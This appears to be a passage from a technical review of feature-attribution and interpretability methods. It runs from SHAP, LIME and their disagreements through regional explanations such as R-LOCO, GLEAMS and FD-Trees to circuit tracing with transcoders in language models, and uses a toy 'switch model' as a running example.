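The direction test treats a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would increase the output, which may explain the poor results. Even in a linear model, a feature that increases the output gets a negative SHAP value whenever it is below its average. The test would therefore score SHAP close to chance on many linear models, even though a user could recover the direction exactly by dividing the SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average. Integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which fits this account because the distance from the minimum is never negative. The sensitivity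 test ignores signs, so this doesn't explain SHAP's poor results on that test.

These results have limited implications for SHAP because it was not designed to predict the effect of small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users who want to predict these effects state their question precisely and then query the model. At A, a user can change x2 and run the model again.

For one feature, such a test can take only a few queries. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature, and an auditor wants to know whether it changes by 0.01 or more at any point while the feature rises by 0.05. Five evenly spaced queries will always detect such a change, because a change of 0.01 at one point implies some change at every point less than 0.01 away. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and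 colleagues estimate that a test needs about 20,000 queries to detect over 90% of sensitive models without ever raising a false alarm.

Direct tests are also limited, because they check only what someone thought to test. Attributions can suggest what to test, even when they can't confirm the answer. Nobody would have tested whether the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" without a reason to suspect it, and a LIME explanation provided that reason.

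### Disagreement between methods

Analysts often run several methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used local explanations at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

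The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on the criminal records of 4,937 defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several of the people tested. The methods disagreed more on a classifier of news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same positions.

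Much of this disagreement follows from the neighbourhoods in Han and colleagues' table. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Both pairs can be right, because the first measures slopes and the second measures contributions.

LIME and KernelSHAP are more closely related, and on images they agreed strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. That figure may overstate their agreement, because the patches came from maps that outline whole objects, which probably left few patches to rank. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which both scored individual pixels, was 0.001.

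Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half of them from the first group, to choose between conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about one explanation matching their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because if a model uses something it shouldn't, the accurate explanation looks wrong.

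Of the 14 people who encountered such conflicts in their work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no clear way to resolve them. A better approach is to decide first whether the question concerns a small change, the removal of a feature or the difference from an average, since that rules out most of the candidate methods. If two methods suited to the same question still give different explanations, the analyst can check both against the model's outputs.

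### Tests on models with known answers

Disagreement doesn't reveal which method is wrong, so some researchers test explanations on models whose correct attributions they can calculate. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) uses models that are sums of separate terms, where the value of each term is its true contribution. When a term involves several features, Carmichael and Scheirer add up the attributions for those features and compare the total with the term's value.

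They tested five methods on 2,000 synthetic formulas and on models trained on four real datasets. The table shows some of the results for the trained models. The error is the cosine distance, which is 0 if the explanation is proportional to the true contributions and 1 if the two are perpendicular. They did not run SHAPR, a version of SHAP with conditional filling, on data with categorical features.

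| Dataset | Model | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Additive curves | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Criminal records | Additive curves | 0.781 | 0.000 | – |
| Criminal records | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 | – |
| Credit (FICO) | Additive curves | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |
| Credit (FICO) | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |
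| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP did best on every dataset, but the test favors it. With marginal filling, the exact Shapley values of the features in a term always add up to that term minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing. An exact calculation would therefore have zero error on every model, with or without interactions. SHAP's errors come from approximation, so the test is a useful check on the software. But it compares only totals, so it can't show whether SHAP divides an interaction sensibly. In the switch model, x1 and x2 both interact with s, so all three features would form one group, and any three numbers with the right total would pass.

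For LIME, the researchers multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value to get a contribution. This gives the wrong contribution for curved functions even if LIME finds the slope perfectly. For x² at x = 1, the slope is 2, so the product is 2, but the true contribution is 1. Part of LIME's error therefore arises because the methods measure different things. SHAPR's errors probably have a similar cause, since conditional filling moves credit between correlated features and the test counts this as a mistake.

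On the synthetic formulas, every method got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. Carmichael and Scheirer infer that the methods can't be expected to do well on ordinary networks, which have more interactions than the test models. For SHAP, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that its estimates need more computation as models become more complex.

### When should similar inputs get different explanations?

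If two applicants with nearly the same records get very different explanations, either the explanations are unreliable or the model really does treat the two differently. The switch model contains several cases:

- The gradient changes between A and B because the model's behaviour does, so the change is correct.
- Two runs of LIME at A can differ because of random sampling, and that difference is an error.
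- If x1 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 at A, the Shapley values change from (0.6, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.3, 0.15, −0.05), although the model still returns x1. This is neither an error nor a change in the model's behaviour. The contribution of x1 has halved, and the switch's value has changed sign because the output is now below x2 instead of above it.

The last kind of change is unavoidable for SHAP and similar methods. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a complete attribution must vary with the input even within a linear region, where the model's slopes are constant.

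Sometimes a good explanation has to change abruptly. Suppose that a score is the distance of x from zero. To raise the score, an applicant at 0.01 should increase x, and an applicant at −0.01 should decrease it. An attribution that changes continuously between these two points has to pass through zero, so it will mislead some applicant between them. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven prove that attribution methods that vary continuously with the input can give the wrong advice near the point where the right advice switches, a result that Bilodeau and colleagues also discuss. Stability is therefore not a virtue in itself, and even a method that gave every input the same explanation would be perfectly stable.

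One way to tell the cases apart is to apply each applicant's explanation to the other. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) defines a score that does this, called mirrored neighbourhood fidelity. It applies the surrogates fitted around nearby inputs to a real data point and measures how far their predictions are from the model's output. The surrogate fitted at A, "the output is x1", is exact for every other input with s = −1 but is off by 0.2 at B. If two surrogates have very different weights but predict each other's inputs equally well, the difference in weights probably comes from the fitting and not the model.

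Li and colleagues use this score to study methods that fit surrogates to real data near each input instead of to altered copies of it. Surrogates are easy to fit in narrow neighbourhoods, but each then depends on very few points and may predict new ones poorly. Their bound on the error at new points is the error on the sample plus a term proportional to ρ/√m, where m is the number of data points and ρ is larger when the neighbourhoods overlap less. When all the neighbourhoods coincide, ρ is 1 and the extra term shrinks as data accumulate, but when none overlap, ρ is √m and the term stays the same however much data there is.

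Li and colleagues tested this with neural networks trained on several small regression datasets. As the neighbourhoods widened, the error on the sample rose steadily, while the error on new points fell over part of the range. At some widths, ρ grew only as about m to the power 0.2 without much loss of accuracy. For 10,000 data points, that is a factor of about 6, compared with 100 if no neighbourhoods overlapped. The result applies to the average over inputs, so it guarantees nothing about any single explanation. They also warn that for data with many features, such as images, practical neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, which would leave each explanation without support from those of similar cases.

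Recomputing the explanation for every input also makes it harder for outsiders to check explanations they have no reason to trust. Günther and colleagues cite several studies showing that a provider can make explanations misleading, and explanations that rely on unrealistic inputs are especially vulnerable. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor, or a group of users, who can see only decisions and their explanations. They pool these and look for contradictions, such as two people who got different decisions even though the same explanation should apply to both. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries such an audit needs. Pooling cannot expose a false explanation that applies to only one person, because it can never contradict anyone else's decision.

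## Is there a workable middle between one input and the whole model?

Splitting the switch model's inputs by the value of s gives two groups, each with an exact linear explanation. Regional explanations apply the same idea to models whose definitions people can't read. The analyst divides the inputs into regions where the model behaves similarly and explains each region separately. A loan applicant receives the explanation for her region, while an auditor reads all the explanations and the rules that separate the regions.

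### Grouping inputs by the features they need

The difficulty is finding the regions when nobody knows in advance that s is the feature to split on. Amoukou and Brunel group inputs by how much worse the predictions become without each feature. Their method, R-LOCO ("regional leave out covariates", a covariate being a feature), has five steps:

1. Train a model to predict the outputs from all the features, and then one more model for each feature, trained without it.
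2. For every input in a dataset, record how much the squared error grows when each feature is left out. This gives one list of losses per input.
3. Cluster the inputs by their lists of losses.
4. Average the losses within each cluster. The average is the explanation for every member.
5. Assign any new input to the cluster whose members are closest to it.

In the switch model, suppose the retrained models are as good as possible. At an input with s = −1, the best prediction without x1 is 0, so leaving out x1 increases the squared error by x1². Leaving out x2 doesn't change the error. Without s, the best prediction is halfway between x1 and x2, so the squared error increases by (x1 − x2)²/4.

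| | x1 | x2 | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.64 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Input B | 0 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Average over s = −1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Average over s = +1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Average over all inputs | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The last row is the global version of the method, LOCO, which does not distinguish the three features. The third row is R-LOCO's explanation of A, and it correctly gives x2 zero. The losses also make the branches easy to separate, because the loss for x1 is larger than the loss for x2 whenever s = −1 and smaller whenever s = +1. Sorting inputs by their Shapley values puts one input in six in the wrong branch.

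Every input with s = −1 gets the same explanation, including those where x1 is close to zero. Squaring also removes the sign, so the applicant learns that x1 matters in her region but not whether raising it would help.

Amoukou and Brunel state that if a cluster lies within one linear region, its scores depend only on the formula for that region. They state this for all features, but their proof covers only those that do not set a boundary between regions. The score of the switch, s, still depends on the other branch. If the model returned 10·x2 when s = +1, the average loss for s among inputs with s = −1 would rise from 0.17 to 8.4. That is reasonable for a feature whose only role is to choose between branches.

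R-LOCO needs only a fixed list of inputs and outputs, so an outsider can use it without access to the model. But it explains the retrained models rather than the original. If x2 is a copy of x1, leaving out either one doesn't reduce the retrained model's performance, so both get a score of zero even if the original model relies heavily on x1.

### How well R-LOCO finds the features in use

Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on an enlarged switch model with six independent features, each uniform on [−1, 1]. The output is x1 + x2 when x6 is zero or negative and x3 + x4 when it is positive, and x5 has no effect. For each input, they took the two features with the highest scores and counted how many were in the active formula. They also tested two harder models with curved terms and products of features. The table gives the share of locally used features that each method found over 50 runs.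 The last row gives the share expected from choosing at random among the scored features.

| Method | Linear formulas | Curved terms | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering the inputs themselves | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LOCO (global) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
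| Random choice | 40% | 33% | 50% |

R-LOCO did best on all three models, but its lead over SHAP on the first is suspiciously large. The exact Shapley values for that model are easy to calculate. They are 0.75 times the feature's value for features in the active formula and 0.25 times for features in the other. Ranking features by the size of their Shapley values would find about 80% of those in use, but SHAP's reported score is 41%, which is what guessing would achieve. Nothing in the described set-up explains the difference. If SHAP scored 80%, R-LOCO would still lead with 97%, but by much less.

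On the third model, R-LOCO's 67% is only moderately better than guessing. That model has two switches and therefore four regions. R-LOCO found 94% of the features when it was given the regions, so the main difficulty is finding the regions. Clustering by losses did only slightly better here than clustering the raw inputs.

The results also depend on what counts as a correct answer. The test treats a feature as important if the active formula contains it, whatever its value. SHAP gives almost no credit to a feature whose value is close to its average, and the test scores this as a mistake. R-LOCO avoids the penalty because it averages over a whole region. The test is therefore more relevant to someone who wants to know which formula applies than to someone who wants to know what produced a particular output.

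Amoukou and Brunel left the switching features out of the scoring because they thought such features may also count as globally important and could bias the comparison. But at A, the switch is the reason x2 has no effect. A method that always ignored switches would not lose points on this test, even though its users would never learn why their explanations differed from other people's.

The paper also gives a model on which R-LOCO fails, x2·sgn(x1), which returns x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when it is negative. Leaving out either feature makes the best guess 0, so both losses are x2² everywhere, and clustering cannot separate the two regions. Amoukou and Brunel propose adding the signed errors to each list and report that this makes the regions easy to distinguish. This works only if x2 always has the same sign. The inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) are in different regions, but both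 have an output of 0.5, losses of 0.25 and signed errors of 0.5. The slopes for x2, +1 and −1, would separate them, but R-LOCO does not use slopes.

On two real datasets, Amoukou and Brunel set each method's highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much the model's error grew. R-LOCO did best throughout on diabetes data, but only for the first three features on Californian house prices. On the house prices, R-LOCO took 34 seconds to set up and 0.03 seconds to explain the test inputs. SHAP took 21 seconds and LIME took 35, nearly all for the explanations. A regional method can therefore save a lot of time if many people need explanations.

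### Fitting the linear pieces once

*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) looks for regions where a linear formula fits the model well. It spreads sample points evenly over the range of the features, runs the model on each point, and fits one linear surrogate to the results. If the fit is poor, it splits the range in two along one feature and fits a new surrogate on each side. It keeps splitting each region until the surrogate explains at least 95% of the output's variance there or too few points remain.

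To choose a split, GLEAMS sorts the points by each feature in turn and keeps a running sum of the errors, weighted by the feature values. If the sum drifts far from zero, the best formula probably changes along that feature. In the switch model, the first surrogate is 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. Its slope is too flat for x1 and too steep for x2 when s = −1, and the reverse when s = +1. The sum therefore drifts furthest when the points are sorted by s, so GLEAMS would split on s and find the switch that MASALA misses.

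To explain an input, GLEAMS finds the box that contains it and reads off the slopes. Unlike LIME, it doesn't have to run the model again. The box also shows where the formula is supposed to hold, which a gradient or a LIME explanation does not. For a global ranking, GLEAMS averages the absolute slopes over all boxes, weighted by their size. In the switch model, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) for (x1, x2, s). The switch scores 0 because it appears only in the rule that separates the boxes, so an auditor has to read the tree of splits as well as the ranking.

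The experiments on trained networks gave mixed results. Visani and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how well the size of each feature's attribution matched how much the output varied with that feature inside the box. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| Dataset, neural network | GLEAMS | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| House sales | −0.19 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
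| Parkinson's disease | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

GLEAMS did well on the wine data but failed on the other two datasets, even though it was scored on its own boxes. Visani and colleagues attribute the failures to the larger number of features, which makes the network's output more complicated, and expect more sample points to help. But the number of points needed to cover a box evenly grows very quickly with the number of features, which limits this remedy. GLEAMS also assumes that all features are continuous.

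### Splitting until the methods agree

Disagreement between explanation methods can also reveal where to split. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, start from a toy model that is the switch model with two unused features added. They compare three measures of global importance that differ only in how they treat interactions. Here are the values for the switch model:

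| Measure | Treatment of interactions | All inputs (x1, x2, s) | Inputs with s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the partial dependence curve | Ignored | (0.083, 0.083, 0) | (0.333, 0, 0) |
| Mean squared SHAP value | Divided equally | (0.104, 0.104, 0.042) | (0.333, 0, 0) |
| Permutation importance | Counted in full for each feature | (0.167, 0.167, 0.167) | (0.333, 0, 0) |

Over all inputs, the three measures disagree most about the switch, assigning it anything from zero to an equal share. Within each branch there are no interactions, so the three measures agree. Laberge and colleagues prove that the local versions of the three methods can disagree only if the model has interactions.

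Their method, FD-Trees, grows a decision tree whose splits remove as much interaction as possible. In the switch model, interactions account for a variance of 0.167. Splitting on x1 at zero would reduce this to 0.104 within the two halves, while splitting on s would remove it completely. In the toy example, where the switch is a continuous feature with a threshold at 0, the tree split on that feature at 0.02.

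Explanations also agree more in small regions because attributions shrink when the comparison group is close to the input, as in Neighbourhood SHAP, and the differences between them shrink too. In a region with a single input, every attribution is zero and agreement is perfect. Laberge and colleagues therefore compared their FD-Trees with random splits and with ordinary regression trees, which group similar outputs, using six datasets and 60 tree-based models. The regression trees produced the smallest attributions, but FD-Trees reduced disagreement more, which supports the claim that they remove interactions and do not just shrink attributions.

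The splits were often meaningful. For a random forest that predicted bicycle rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. But every tree split on it first, separating the commuting pattern of working days from that of other days. For random forests trained on census incomes, the first split always separated married from unmarried people.

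*XALIGN* (2026), which displays several methods' attributions side by side, notes that agreement between the methods does not prove a learned relationship correct or causal. It treats disagreement as a useful signal of interactions, sparse data or unstable behaviour. An analyst who reports only the regions where methods agree would lose this information.

### The cost of more regions

Each extra region gives the auditor one more explanation to read. An FD-Tree with three levels of splits has up to eight regions, each with its own ranking. Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that this takes users more effort, but consider it necessary to describe the model faithfully. Explanations can also be misleading at the edges of regions. If a tree splits on age at 40, the explanation for age changes abruptly there, even if the model's output changes smoothly.

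In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly disagreement falls as the tree grows. For a neural network trained on the bicycle data, the gap between single-input curves and the partial dependence curve fell to 26% of its original size with one level of splits, 10% with two and 3% with three. The gap between marginal and conditional filling fell to 37%, 15% and 11%. These results are not compared with random splits, so some of the reduction may come simply from using smaller regions.

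A few regions are enough when the model's behaviour changes abruptly, as it does between working days and weekends, but smooth interactions need more. For the product x1·x2, with both features uniform on [−1, 1], dividing the inputs into K equal slices along x2 leaves 1/K² of the interaction's variance unexplained. Reducing that to 1% takes ten slices, each with a slightly different slope for x1, whereas a much shorter formula could describe the interaction with one product.

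Models with several switches are harder to explain region by region, because each switch can double the number of regions. A model that adds up ten separate switch models has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear regions, although twenty lines describe it completely. Regional explanations therefore work well as a middle ground only if a few features control most of the changes in the model's behaviour.

Herbinger and colleagues reduce the number of regions by allowing pairwise interactions inside them. One of their example functions returns x1 + 0.7·x1·x2 when x3 is positive and −x1 + 0.7·x1·x4 when it is negative. If explanations may include pairwise interactions, a single split on x3 is enough. The reader then has to understand a surface for each pair of features instead of a curve for each feature.

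Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, instead group features that interact. They prove that if no interactions remain between groups, the explanation methods agree on the groups' attributions. In the switch model, however, all three features belong in one group. The methods would correctly agree that this group is responsible for the entire output, but the user would learn nothing from that.

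### The linear regions of a ReLU network

A relu network already divides its input space into regions where a linear explanation is exact, because its slopes change only when a unit switches on or off. In the switch model's two-unit network, these are the two regions an analyst would want.

Larger networks have too many regions to list. Each unit in the first layer divides the inputs along a flat boundary. With two features, 100 units can create up to 5,051 regions. With ten features, the maximum is about 19 trillion, and later layers can divide these regions further. A trained network may have far fewer, but if most regions contain no more than one data point, explaining each region amounts to giving the gradient at each input.

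An analyst can merge neighbouring regions with similar slopes, which is roughly what GLEAMS does. But the boundaries of a network's regions are usually slanted, while GLEAMS and FD-Trees split along one feature at a time. They need a staircase of small boxes to follow the slanted boundary of relu(x1 + x2). Visani and colleagues report that GLEAMS perfectly recovered two toy models, but both were built from rectangular boxes. They note that a real network's regions have more complicated shapes.

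### A graph for one prompt

The choice between explaining one input and explaining all inputs also arises for the internal workings of language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of one). The main components of their layers are attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position takes from the others, depend smoothly on the text, so a language model has no exactly linear regions even if its MLPs use relu units.

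Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, make the model linear around one prompt by holding parts of it fixed. They first train a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLPs using internal features that are easier to interpret. It can have millions of these features, but only a hundred or so are active at each position. (They are directions in the model's activations, not inputs, so they are called transcoder features here.) For each prompt, the researchers then make three changes:

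- They replace the MLPs with the transcoder.
- At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's imitation.
- They freeze the attention patterns, and the denominators that the model uses to rescale its activations, at the values they have for this prompt.

The altered model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The total input to each transcoder feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones, and each contribution is

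activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection.

This is the gradient-times-input rule applied inside the model. The contributions are the edges of an attribution graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. Since a graph can have millions of edges, Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but the graph can still have tens of thousands of edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that computing a graph takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Interpreting a graph takes longer. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the procedure to a model that also reads images, human experts have to derive the final circuit from the graph.

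In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a model has to complete the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already given. The graph has three main paths leading to "DAG", one from each of the remaining words.

The exact match on the prompt comes from the added corrections, so it does not show that the transcoder works the way the model does. Without the corrections, the best transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same next token as the model on only half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore checked the graphs by changing the activity of transcoder features in the original model. The effects were mostly consistent with the graphs.

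Freezing attention also hides some causes. The word "National" has little influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph does not explain. Suppose a language model implemented the switch model with attention, so that s determined whether the last position read x1 or x2. With the attention frozen at A, the graph would have an edge from x1 to the output and none from s or x2. Like the gradient, the graph would be correct at A but would not show that flipping s changes which value the model reads.

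### Weights that hold for every prompt

Some connections between transcoder features do not depend on the prompt. An earlier feature adds a fixed vector to the model's running state, and a later feature responds to a fixed direction in that state. The dot product of that vector and direction is the constant weight of the direct connection between the features. *DifFRACT* (2026) makes the same distinction for an image generator, where paths through MLPs alone have fixed weights, but the graphs are still specific to each prompt because of frozen attention.

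A list of these constant weights does not provide the global explanation that the graphs lack. Millions of transcoder features share the same state, so almost every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. Even a large weight has no effect on the model's behaviour if no text ever activates both features. When they listed the strongest connections of a transcoder feature that promotes names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games.

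One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two ends are active together:

adjusted weight = weight × average(as · at) / average(at),

where as and at are the activations of the earlier and later transcoder features. If the two are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. With this adjustment, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. But some extremely small weights moved to the top of the list just because their ends were often active together, and the method handles inhibition poorly. It also covers only direct connections, leaving out those that pass through attention. The adjusted weights are no longer a property of the model alone, since a different collection of text would change them.

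The other remedy is to explain the model over one region of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the transcoder features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. Some transcoder features detect one of the numbers, others respond to combinations such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and these feed into features for the sum. Restricting the prompts to addition made the weights easier to interpret, much as splitting on s helps explain the switch model, but the researchers knew in advance which region they wanted.

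### Pooling graphs over prompts

Recent work also combines the graphs of several prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) looks for the transcoder features involved in a single fact. It words the fact in several ways, scores every feature on each wording, and discards those that move in different directions on different wordings. It then combines the scores with a power mean:

pooled score = (average of scoreʳ)^(1/r).

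The exponent r affects which features rank as most important. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four wordings, and another scores 4 on one wording and 0 on the rest. With r = 1/2, their pooled scores are 1 and 0.25, so the consistent feature ranks first. With r = 2, the scores are 1 and 2, so the order reverses. Circuit-Diff reports both versions.

Discarding features whose effects change direction makes sense when the prompts are rewordings of one fact, because the change is probably noise. If the prompts differ in substance, though, this rule could discard the most important feature. For example, flipping the switch from −1 to +1 raises the output at some inputs and lowers it at others, so the rule would discard the switch.

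An analyst who pools graphs must also decide what the graphs should explain. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* builds two graphs for each prompt, one for the next token and one for a probe's score, such as a toxicity score. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the parts found only in the probe's graph lowered the average toxicity score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing the parts found only in the next-token graph changed the token every time but left the score at 102. A graph of the next token may therefore omit most of what the model has detected in the text, however many prompts the analyst pools.

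Circuits that look different may be the same mechanism, so it can be hard to tell how many groups of prompts to pool separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits found from different kinds of input in five models. Where two circuits shared a connection, the distribution of its importance over positions in the text differed by one or two percentage points. The paper does not treat this as evidence of specialised circuits, because it did not test whether position-specific circuits for one kind of input also worked on the others. Rai and colleagues ran that kind of transfer test on whole circuits, and it is a better guide than the appearance of the graphs to where one region ends and another begins.

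### Can a circuit show when a feature matters?

One argument for studying circuits is that they can reveal when a model relies on a feature. For example, a classifier might recognise dolphins by the blue background when they are in water and by their shape otherwise. LIME would highlight the background in every picture of a dolphin in water, and an analyst who had seen only such pictures would have no reason to suspect that the model also uses shape. An analyst who had found the circuit that responds to the background could search for all the inputs that activate it, perhaps with a verifier, and so learn when the model relies on the background.

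The switch model supports the argument. At A, the second unit of its network is off, so it affects neither the output nor the gradient. But anyone who reads the weights can see that the unit computes relu(x2 + s), so it is on when x2 + s is positive. With s = −1, that never happens, and with s = +1, it happens for every x2 above −1. The analyst learns both rules and the condition that separates them without seeing an input like B.

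This is much harder for a large model. The graph for a single prompt contains only the transcoder features that are active on it, so graphs of sea pictures would omit the circuit for shape, just as LIME does. The analyst would have to go back to the constant weights, with their interference. If attention selects the rule, circuit tracing freezes the part of the model that contains the condition. A verifier can in principle search all inputs, but this can take impractically long for a large network and may return meaningless pixel patterns that happen to activate the circuit. Even a correct list of the inputs that activate a circuit does not prove that the output depends on that circuit, since another part of the model may override it. The analyst would still have to switch the circuit off and observe the effect.

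Methods that treat the model as a black box can also find such conditions if the data include both kinds of case. FD-Trees found the switch using only inputs and outputs, and an analyst who had pictures of dolphins, some in the water and some out of it, could compare the two groups directly. Circuits have a distinctive advantage for conditions that the data do not cover, where averaging or clustering existing explanations cannot help.
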